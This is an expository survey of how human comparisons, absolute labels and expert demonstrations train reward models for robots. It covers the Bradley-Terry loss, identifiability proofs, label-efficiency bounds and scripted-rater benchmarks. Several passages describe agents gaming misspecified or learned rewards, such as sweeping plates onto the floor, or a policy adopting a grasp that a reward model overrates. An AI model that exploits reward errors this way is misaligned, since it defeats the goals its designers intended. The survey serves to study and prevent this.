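# Human preference data and expert labels for training the reward models of embodied agents

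## What a reward model is and what raters and experts supply

An embodied agent is a program that acts through a body, such as a robot arm on a workbench or a jointed figure in a physics simulator. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to train it. The agent tries out behaviour, receives a number called the reward after each step, and shifts towards behaviour that gets more reward. Engineers used to write a formula for the reward in each task, and many still do. A reward model replaces that formula with a neural network that learns to score behaviour from human input, which may be a choice between two video clips, a mark of success or failure, or a recording of a person doing the task. Some of that input comes from crowd workers with a page of instructions, and some from professional robot operators.

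### Why hand-written rewards fall short

A hand-written reward for putting a bowl on a plate might combine the remaining distance with a bonus once the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and object mainly that an engineer has to repeat the work for every new task.

For a task like clearing a table, knowing what reward to write is a bigger problem than the cost of writing it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which it is unclear how to write a reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. If an engineer rewards the robot for each object that leaves the tabletop, it can earn full marks by sweeping the plates onto the floor. A penalty for breakage rules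 that out, but the robot can still pile the dirty plates on a chair. Each fix covers only the failure that prompted it. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) says a reward for setting a table ought to cover the arrangement of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, which includes not pointing knives at them.

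Measurement is also harder on a physical robot. In a simulator, code can read the position of every plate, but *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such quantities are often noisy, incomplete or unavailable on a physical robot. A person watching the robot can usually see whether the table is clear, which is the main reason to learn the reward from people. The learned reward can still be unreliable. Liang and colleagues cite a real-robot study in which learned reward models gave high scores to behaviour that human evaluators rejected because it was unsafe or only looked like the task.

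### Policy, reward, return and segment

At each time step the agent receives an observation, typically camera images and joint positions, and takes an action, such as a set of joint velocities. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the action based on the observation. The reward is a number given for each step, and the return is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour. If a robot earns 1 for each cup it puts in the sink and 0 at all other times, an episode in which it puts four cups in the sink has a return of 4, however long it takes. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

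A segment is a short run of consecutive observations and actions, which a rater sees as a video clip. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Torne and colleagues showed raters two whole episodes instead, arguing that short clips from different stages of a long task are hard to compare.

In its simplest form, a reward model $\hat r$ takes one observation and one action and returns a number. Adding those numbers over a segment gives the segment's predicted return, $\hat R$. Raters who compare clips judge each clip as a whole and don't supply a value of $\hat r$ for any step, so the model has to learn from many clips which moments mattered.

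### The form of the label and the skill of the labeller

The contrast between "preferences" and "expert labels" combines two separate questions about what form the label takes and who gives it. A comparison records which of two pieces of behaviour is better, or that they are equal. An absolute label rates one piece of behaviour on its own, as a success or failure, a score, or a degree of progress. A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the task, often by operating the robot remotely. The person giving the label may be a non-expert rater or someone with training in the task or the system.

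In practice, the form of feedback and the skill of the person giving it tend to go together, because a demonstration usually takes skill and a comparison often does not. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) use the analogy of a sports coach, who gives useful feedback despite being unable to perform at the athlete's level. But the coach is also an expert. An experiment that tests comparisons from contractors against demonstrations from trained operators changes both the form of feedback and the skill of the people giving it, so its result cannot be attributed to either one alone.

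In some studies, specialists also supply comparisons. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) reports 752 comparison labels from 29 annotators, mostly specialists in computer science and robotics, and 327 from one acquaintance with no knowledge of either field, who used the same interface. Specialists also compare finished policies to evaluate them. For *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions ran pairs of anonymous policies back to back on a robot arm, making 612 pairwise comparisons in total, according to *RoboColosseum* (2026).

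Lay people can give success labels. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021), crowd annotators watched robot videos and wrote an instruction that the robot had completed in each. If it reached for a marker and missed, they were to write something like "Reach to the marker", not "pick up the marker". Each instruction was therefore a judgement of success, and the project gathered 6,000 of them, two for each of 3,000 episodes. For *RoboCat* (2023), a policy for several kinds of robot arm, the researchers judged success by eye when they reported results, because their trained success detectors were only about 90% accurate.

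Demonstrations also come from both crowds and experts. *RoboCrowd* (2024) gathered them from crowdsourced users on tasks such as picking out a particular sweet, alongside expert recordings. In *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), an expert operator watched a robot fold laundry or make espresso and took over the controls when it went wrong.

| Form of label | From a non-expert | From an expert |
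|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Contractors choose the better of two short clips after reading a one- or two-sentence task description (Christiano and colleagues) | Evaluators at robotics laboratories compare two anonymous policies on the same scene (*RoboArena*) |
| Absolute label | Crowd annotators write down only what the robot completed (*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*) | Researchers judge by eye whether each test episode succeeded (*RoboCat*) |
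| Demonstration | Crowdsourced users operate a robot to fetch sweets (*RoboCrowd*) | A trained operator takes over mid-task and corrects the robot (Amin and colleagues) |

The data in some cells was not used to train a reward model. *RoboArena* used its comparisons to rank policies, and *RoboCat* used its judgements to measure results. They show that the combination is workable, but not that it trains a good reward.

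"Expert" can mean someone who knows the learning method, someone with a background in robotics, or someone skilled at operating the controls, and a person may be one of these without the others. Projects also combine experts with lay workers. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 crowd workers with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. The authors themselves acted as the experts. They wrote five worked examples for the workers to study and a small set of reference answers, then threw out labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. The resulting dataset contains lay workers' labels held to an expert standard.

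The form of a label matters whether a rater or an expert supplies it. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. However, a comparison doesn't show how good either attempt is in absolute terms, so one of two very poor attempts can still be marked as better.

### The training loop

Training on comparisons runs as a loop, which Christiano and colleagues established in simulation in 2017.

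1. The agent acts. Its policy starts out random, and a program stores everything it does.
2. The program chooses pairs of segments. It draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as the rater will see. Three versions of the reward model, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers so far, predict the winner of each pair, and the pairs on which they disagree most go to the rater. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation to picking the most informative question, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.
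3. The rater watches the two clips and picks the first, the second, "equally good" or "can't compare".
4. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, using the predicted rewards as though they were real ones. The changed policy produces new behaviour, from which the program draws new pairs.

The steps run in parallel, so the robot does not have to wait while a rater decides. Raters answer more questions early on than later.

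Collecting comparisons throughout training matters because an improving policy reaches situations that no rater has judged. The reward model still produces scores there, some of them too high, and training pushes the policy toward high scores. New comparisons correct these errors. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal, and an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

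In offline training, the agent does not act until its policy is ready. Yuan and colleagues begin with a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. Raters compare segments from the dataset, and the reward model learns from their answers, then assigns a predicted reward to every step in the dataset. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled data. This is cheaper and easier to repeat, and on a physical robot it avoids thousands of clumsy trials. The drawback is that raters see only the behaviour in the dataset, and nobody sees what the new policy does in time to correct the reward.

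Work on physical robots often combines online and offline training. Torne and colleagues think standard online algorithms waste too much robot time, so they train in batches. Raters compare stored episodes, and the reward model and policy learn from this data. The robot then runs the new policy, and the new episodes are stored for another round of comparisons.

### From an answer to a loss

To learn from a comparison, the reward model needs a rule that connects its scores with the rater's choice. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ with predicted returns $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

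$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}.$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the returns, just as the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

Suppose a robot carries a cup to the sink in one clip and nudges it along the table in another. The reward model gives the clips returns of 3 and 2. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first clip is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. Returns of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%, so a return of 3 has no meaning on its own. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize the predicted rewards to a mean of zero before the policy uses them.

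Under this rule, the predicted chance of a "wrong" answer falls almost to zero when the gap is large enough, but real raters occasionally make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random, with either clip equally likely to be chosen. The prediction becomes $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, which is about 71%.

Training then compares the prediction with the answer. The program stores the answer as a pair of weights $\mu$: (1, 0) if the rater chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

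$$\text{loss} = -\mu(1)\,\ln \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) \;-\; \mu(2)\,\ln \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1),$$

and training adjusts the network to make the total over all comparisons as small as possible. For the two clips with the cup, the possible answers give these losses:

| Rater's answer | Weights | Loss, plain formula | Loss, one answer in ten random | Effect on the gap between the returns |
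|---|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | (1, 0) | 0.31 | 0.35 | Widens it a little |
| Second is better | (0, 1) | 1.31 | 1.23 | Narrows it strongly |
| Equally good | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.79 | Narrows it a little |
| Can't compare | none | none | none | The program discards the pair |

In the plain formula, the correction's strength is the difference between the predicted chance and the first weight. If the predicted chance is 0.73, an answer for the first clip pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.27 (1 minus 0.73), and an answer for the second pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. A tie pulls the gap towards zero with a strength of 0.23, so ties carry information and are worth keeping.

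The allowance for random answers makes little difference to this pair, but it matters when the predicted returns are far apart. If they were 10 and 0 and the rater hit the wrong key, the plain formula would give a loss of 10, enough for that one slip to outweigh dozens of sound answers. The allowance reduces the loss to about 3.

The formula assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that their choices become closer to random as two clips get closer in quality. It has no term for who gave the answer, so an engineer's choice and a newcomer's choice have the same weight in the loss unless someone changes the method.

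Raters can also have no obvious answer when asked which of two episodes is better overall. Torne and colleagues describe a robot serving toast that used its gripper fingers in one episode when it should have used the spatula, and in the other used the spatula but dropped the toast. Raters therefore compare the episodes separately on hygiene, speed or any other quality they name, and the reward model receives the name of the quality as an extra input. The loss is the one above, summed over the qualities.

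### Demonstrations, scores and success labels

Demonstrations can be useful without a reward model. In behavioural cloning, the network learns by supervised learning to take the action that the demonstrator took in each situation. As Zhang, Torabi and colleagues explain, small errors then compound because each one takes the agent further from the situations in the recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated actions score highest, trains a policy on that function, compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, and repeats. Most versions need new expert demonstrations whenever the task changes, according to *Robometer* (2026). A third method, adversarial imitation, trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and trains the agent to behave so that the classifier can't tell them apart. Some robots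 are also hard to use for demonstrations. For example, few people could control a many-jointed robot of non-human shape through a good run, though they would recognise one.

Scores turn into a training signal more directly. Yuan and colleagues have a rater mark a segment good, average or bad, and the network learns to predict that mark, stored as a whole number. *FLORA* (2026) uses a finer scheme in which annotators time-stamp each action in an episode and grade it as success, normal, suboptimal or failure. Scores are difficult to calibrate because one rater's "average" may be another's "good", and the network has to fit both.

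Success labels are the coarsest of the absolute labels. One of the two common ways to use them is to train a classifier that judges each video frame and to treat its output as the reward. Labelling every frame by hand would be slow, so the annotators for *RoboCat* marked only the moments when a task went from unsolved to solved or back, and a program filled in the frames between. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) used the same kind of labels, with a positive reward for every frame in which the task was solved and zero for the rest, so the reward returned to zero if the robot accidentally undid its work.

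The other way takes one label for a whole episode and spreads it over the steps. Amin and colleagues use the rule

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the episode succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. Take a successful episode that has 50 steps left to run. The return from that point is −50. In a failed episode at the same point it is −50 − $C_{\text{fail}}$, far lower. A second network, the value function, learns to predict this remaining return from the camera images and the instruction, and so one yes-or-no answer per episode yields an estimate, at every moment, of how far off success is. The policy then trains on all the stored actions, each with a flag that marks whether it did sufficiently better than the value function predicted.

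Amin and colleagues make an exception for actions from an expert's correction. They flag all of these actions as good, whatever the value function predicted, and say this is reasonable only if experts always correct well. They also write that even expert operators cannot guarantee interventions of consistent quality.

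## What mathematics says about comparisons and expert labels

Even unlimited labels may not determine the reward function. Two different reward functions can lead an expert to act identically, and then no number of demonstrations will distinguish them. Two reward functions can also produce the same answer to every comparison. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible for each kind of data. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data has the same best policy.

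### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Results about demonstrations need an assumption about how the expert chooses actions. One such assumption is that the expert always takes a best action and, when several tie, takes each of them some of the time. Under this assumption, the recordings show which actions are best in the states the expert visits, but little else. A robot could learn that the cup belongs in the sink, but not how much worse smashing the cup is than leaving it on the table.

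The other common assumption is that the expert makes worse mistakes less often. The chance of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ is zero for the best action and more negative the more reward an action loses, and a larger $\beta$ means a more careful expert. How often the expert makes a mistake therefore indicates how much reward the mistake loses. Under this assumption, Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of change to the reward are undetectable in situations the expert can reach.

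Potential shaping is harmless. It changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that equals zero once the episode has ended, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode the added terms cancel except at the start, so the returns of all policies from a given starting state shift by the same amount.

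The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a robot pushes a glass along a table and the glass falls one time in ten. A reward of +1 when it stays and −9 when it falls averages 0, the same as a reward of 0 for both outcomes, so an expert would behave identically under either. On a slippery table where the glass falls three times in ten, the first reward averages −2 and the second still averages 0, so a robot that had learned the second would have no incentive to stop pushing.

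Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever an action has different effects in the training environment and the new one. The demonstrations then put no limit on the average reward the model may give in the new environment. This applies to robots that train in simulation and then work on a physical table. But the proof requires the reward to depend on the outcome of an action, as it does with the glass.

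### What comparisons add

Comparing a clip in which the glass falls with one in which it stays distinguishes the two rewards immediately. If raters compare segments of every length and make errors at exactly the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen. If they compare only whole episodes, the comparisons determine the reward only up to a harmless form of shaping.

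Comparisons show how much better one clip is than another only if raters sometimes make errors. A clip that wins 73% of the time is a little better than its rival, and one that wins 95% of the time is a lot better. Raters who never err reveal only the order. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes that raters always rank the same way. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. If a robot must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, the gamble is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, so the comparisons don't determine what the robot should do.

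The error rate also has to follow a known curve. In another example from Wang and colleagues, raters prefer the best outcome to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80%, and the best to the worst 90.3%. A logistic curve fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve made of straight lines fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst is slightly worse than the middle outcome under the logistic curve and slightly better under the other. (The published proof swaps the two percentages, which makes the gamble worse than the middle outcome under both curves.) The example proves that assuming the wrong curve can mislead a robot, though the margins here are tiny.

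| Unlimited data | Assumption about the labeller | What stays open | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Never errs | Any change that keeps the same actions best where the expert goes | Yes, from the same starting states |
| Demonstrations | Errs less often when a mistake costs more, at a known rate | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's outcomes | Yes |
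| Comparisons of segments of any length | Errs at the logistic rate | Nothing that can happen | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole episodes | Errs at the logistic rate | Shaping that is equal at all starting states | Yes |
| Comparisons of either kind | Never errs | The scale at least, and sometimes much more | Not when outcomes are uncertain |

Combining demonstrations with comparisons can help, since Skalse and colleagues also prove that two data sources together leave less ambiguity about the reward function than either does alone, provided neither already contains all the information in the other. They think data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity too.

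### A constant that equal-length clips cannot reveal

The strongest result for comparisons requires comparing clips of different lengths, including a single step with an empty clip. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when the lengths are restricted. If both clips always have the same length, comparisons cannot identify a constant added to the reward of every step, because it cancels out.

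Take a robot that starts with a cup in its gripper. The episode ends when it puts the cup in the sink, when it drops the cup, or after 50 steps. The true reward is −1 per step, plus 20 for the sink and minus 20 for a drop. Adding 2 to every step raises the return of any 25-step clip by 50, so the gap between two such clips stays the same and so does the predicted preference. The returns of whole episodes, however, change a great deal:

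| Behaviour | True reward | 2 added to each step | 4 taken from each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the sink at step 10 | **10** | 30 | −30 |
| Cup in the sink at step 50 | −30 | **70** | −230 |
| Cup dropped at step 1 | −21 | −19 | **−25** |

Of these three behaviours, prompt delivery scores highest under the true reward. If the constant is added, the robot scores highest by standing about until the last moment, and if it is subtracted, by dropping the cup at once. All three reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. Normalizing the predicted rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues do, picks one constant, but comparisons of equal-length clips cannot show that it is the right one.

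The problem disappears if every episode has the same length, because the constant then changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. Comparisons between whole episodes of different lengths also reveal the constant. The success-label rule of Amin and colleagues avoids the problem because an engineer sets the penalties for each step and for failure by hand.

### How many labels a reward model needs

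A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information. Ten episodes can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 21.8, so a full ranking takes at least 22 comparisons even if the rater never makes a mistake. If each answer is right only 73% of the time, it carries at most 0.16 bits, and a reliable ranking takes at least about 136 comparisons.

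A reward model can do better than this because it scores clips by features they share. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, which is roughly the case when training adjusts only the last layer of a network. Leaving out a small regularization term, they show that after $n$ comparisons the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^*$ satisfy

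$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2\, n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a constant. The left side is the typical error in the predicted gap between two options, taken over the pairs that raters compared. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many.

The quantity $\alpha$ is the slope of the logistic curve at its flattest point, and a small $\alpha$ can make the bound too loose to be useful. The slope falls from 0.197 at a reward gap of 1 to 0.0066 at a gap of 5, which multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 875. When one clip is far better than the other, nearly every rater picks it, so the answers hardly show whether the gap is 5 or 8.

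The choice of which clips raters compare also affects the error. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2015 analysis of $d$ separate items, shows that with $n$ comparisons the squared error falls as $d^2/n$ if raters compare every item with every other, or every item with one common item. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the error is at least of order $d^3/n$. The same lower bound applies to two groups of items linked by a single compared pair, which is close to what happens if raters compare early clips with early clips and late ones with late ones. In crowd experiments on judging areas, ages and distances, comparing all pairs generally worked best and the chain worst.

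A demonstration can convey more information than a comparison. With four actions and ten steps, there are about a million possible episodes, so choosing one conveys up to 20 bits. In the bound that Zhu and colleagues derive for inverse reinforcement learning, however, the error grows with the number of possible episodes. They suggest that a different analysis could improve the bound, so it is poor evidence that demonstrations are inefficient.

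### Why a good fit to the labels can give a bad policy

The bound on error covers only pairs like those the raters compared, and training can take the policy well outside them.

Suppose a robot can use three grasps. Grasp A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. Raters compare A with B a thousand times and A with C once. C has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, the fitted reward model ranks C above A, and a policy that follows the model always uses C. The model fits its labels as well as any model could. Another ten thousand comparisons of A with B wouldn't reveal the mistake, and neither would a test on held-out labels, because C would hardly ever appear in them.

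Zhu and colleagues prove a formal version of this for a problem with four actions, where the policy that follows the best-fitting reward falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. They also simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size. With more comparisons, the error on the data shrank, but the policy still performed poorly.

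They propose pessimism, which judges each policy by the lowest return that any plausible reward function gives it. Grasp C has been in only one comparison, so its plausible scores run from high to very low, and the robot prefers A. With pessimism, the shortfall on the four-action problem falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In general, the shortfall is at most the error bound above multiplied by a coverage term, which is small when the compared pairs span the features of the best policy's behaviour. Raters therefore need to judge pairs that bear on good behaviour, but not every kind of behaviour. If none of the data bears on good behaviour, the guarantee extends only to the best policy that the data covers.

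This suggests that expert recordings are useful for more than showing correct actions. Adding them to the clips being compared can provide the coverage that a clumsy robot's own attempts lack, and a non-expert can still make the comparisons.

Exact pessimism may be impractical with a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point to offline reinforcement learning algorithms that approximate it, and to penalties that keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

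### Asking for comparisons during training

Another way to get coverage is to ask about new behaviour as it appears. Wang and colleagues show how an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. Their procedure starts with one episode of random behaviour as a baseline and keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new episode:

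1. The procedure checks whether the remaining reward functions roughly agree on how much better the episode is than the baseline. If they do, it returns that value and no human is involved.
2. If they disagree, raters compare the episode with the baseline many times. If 73% of them prefer the new episode, the logistic curve converts this into a reward gap of about 1.
3. The procedure discards the reward functions that don't fit and returns the measured gap.

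The robot needs no more episodes than it would with a known reward, and the number of questions depends on how complex the reward function is, not on how long training takes. Learning the whole reward first can take much more work. Wang and colleagues argue that, without a good existing dataset, finding suitable behaviour to label is at least as hard an exploration problem as reinforcement learning. This fits with Christiano and colleagues' finding that collecting all the comparisons at the start produced only partial rewards.

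The guarantee could require a lot of raters' time. If returns can differ by 10, the slope $\alpha$ is about 0.000045, and the bound on the number of questions contains $1/\alpha^2$, or nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound grows exponentially with the range of returns and conjecture that a finer analysis could reduce this growth. The random baseline adds a practical problem, because a competent robot will beat it every time and the answers will stop being informative. The procedure also needs independent answers to the same question, so asking one person 50 times won't work.

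Most of this theory concerns algorithms that estimate the value of actions. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) analyses algorithms that adjust the policy directly and attributes the small amount of feedback such training needs to the efficiency of the reward-learning procedure.

### When comparing beats scoring

A score seems to contain more information than a comparison, since two scores can be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this on crowd workers in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*. In each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 workers to either score or compare, then converted the scores into comparisons.

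| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time for the comparing version | Time for the scoring version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
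| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Relevance and taglines have no true answer, so the figures for those two tasks show how often workers disagreed. Comparing produced fewer errors or disagreements in all seven tasks, though the difference was very small for taglines. The times are for a whole task, and each comparison covers two items, so the times don't show that a single comparison is quicker than a single score.

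Lower error per label doesn't settle the matter, because each comparison still carries only one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore model a score as the true quality plus random noise of standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and a comparison as the sign of the true difference plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma_o$. With $n$ labels spread evenly over $d$ items, and $n$ large enough, the best achievable squared error per item is

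$$\text{scoring: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad \text{comparing: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

Here $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative normal curve and true qualities lie between $-B$ and $B$. Both errors shrink in proportion to $d/n$, so which method is better depends on the noise, not on the number of items or labels. Comparing is certain to have the smaller error if $\sigma_o^2 < \kappa^2\sigma_c^2/5$.

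That condition is far too strict to use directly. With $B = 1$ and $\sigma_o = 1$, it guarantees that comparing is better than scoring only if the noise in the scores is about 100 times as large as the noise in the comparisons. It guarantees that scoring is better only if the noise in the scores is below 0.0042. It doesn't settle the cases in between, which include any realistic one. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few labels of each kind where the truth is known and measuring the noise.

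They also estimated the true values from the labels of five workers at a time, in the three tasks that allowed it. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances (0.168, against 0.330 for scores) and gave a slightly lower error for piano notes. Scores gave a marginally lower error for spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of label were about equally noisy. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks. When a robot has to weigh risks, its reward model needs more than a ranking, so the errors in the estimated values matter more here.

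The amount of noise depends on the labeller as well as on the form of the label. An experienced judge with a clear scale might give scores consistent enough to work better than comparisons, even on a task where a crowd worker's scores do not.

### What the proofs assume

The Bradley–Terry results assume that all of a rater's answers reflect one reward function. A rater who usually prefers A to B and B to C must then usually prefer A to C. Wang and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people's preferences were cyclic, which no reward function can represent. They propose looking instead for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. Such a policy always exists, but it may have to be random. If raters prefer fast behavior to careful, careful to quiet, and quiet to fast, each by the same margin, the policy chooses among the three at random with equal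 probability, which would make a household robot unpredictable.

Other technical assumptions also matter for robots. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward model's features stay fixed during training, and their guarantee for whole episodes requires exact knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations rarely match either of the standard models of an expert. Experiments with raters have also found departures from the logistic formula.

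These models can represent greater skill only as less random error in a labeller's choices, through a larger $\beta$ or a smaller $\sigma$. But an untrained rater may also make consistent mistakes, such as preferring a fast grasp that an engineer knows will damage the gripper. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but if most raters share a mistake, the reward model learns that mistake more precisely.

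## Experiments with scripted raters

Much of the evidence on how many comparisons a reward model needs comes from experiments without human raters. Instead, a program called a scripted rater adds up the true reward of every step in each of two clips and picks the clip with the larger total. The learning algorithm receives only the choice, not the reward. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) write in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that, apart from a few demonstrations such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg, most preference research in robotics uses scripted raters because human labels cost too much. Muslimani and Taylor (2025) found a narrow majority in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, where 23 of 45 studies from 2012 to 2024 used no raters from outside the research team. Of the other 22, only 41% included non-experts.

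Simulated tests are still common for methods meant for real users. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for exoskeletons and other assistive devices, and tests it on four simulated figures with artificial errors in the labels.

### Why a program stands in for the rater

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) introduced *B-Pref*, a benchmark that later work still follows. They tested each method on four tasks with six kinds of scripted rater, ten times per combination, for a total of 240 training runs per method. At 1,000 comparisons a run, human raters would have to give 240,000 answers for each method.

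Scripted raters also let experimenters measure exactly how well an agent has learned from the rater's preferences. They can't do this with human raters, whose reward functions are unknown. With a scripted rater, the experimenter computes the agent's true return and divides it by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A score of 1 means that the agent trained on comparisons did as well as the one trained on the true reward.

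The perfect scripted rater works like an expert who never tires. It applies the exact goal and detects a difference of a hundredth of a reward point between clips that would look identical to a person. The benchmark also uses dense rewards, which give partial credit throughout a task, so the rater can rank two failed attempts by how close they came to success. It judges each clip by its summed reward, as the Bradley–Terry loss assumes. These experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about comparisons as a form of label, but very little about lay people as raters.

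### Five imperfect raters

To make the answers less ideal, Lee and colleagues wrote a rater with adjustable faults. For clips of $H$ steps with true rewards $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$, it prefers the first clip with probability

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,(r^1_t - r^2_t)\right)}$$

and then reverses its answer with probability $\epsilon$. A large $\beta$ makes it careful, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes the early part of the clip count for less. Each imperfect rater changes one setting of the perfect one.

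| Rater | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None ($\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$) | Always picks the larger total |
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | Errs often when the totals are close, rarely when they are far apart |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Judges mainly by the end: the last 10 of 50 steps carry 65% of the weight |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however clear the difference |
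| Skipping | Threshold on the better clip | Discards the pair if neither clip earns enough |
| Equal | Threshold on the difference | Answers "equally good" if the totals are close |

The two thresholds are each a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average clip, so they rise as the agent improves. If a 1,000-step episode earns 600 on average, a 50-step clip earns 30 and the threshold is 3. The stochastic rater does not adjust in this way. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 between the totals gives 73% correct answers and a gap of 5 gives 99%, so the same setting produces a careless rater on a task with small rewards and a nearly perfect one on a task with large rewards.

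Two of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite. In one, a simulated two-legged figure has to walk, and in the other, a four-legged one does. The other two come from Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm has to press a button in one task and sweep an object into a goal in the other. Lee and colleagues trained agents with PEBBLE, a method from the same year that needs fewer labels, and with an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and equal raters, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones.

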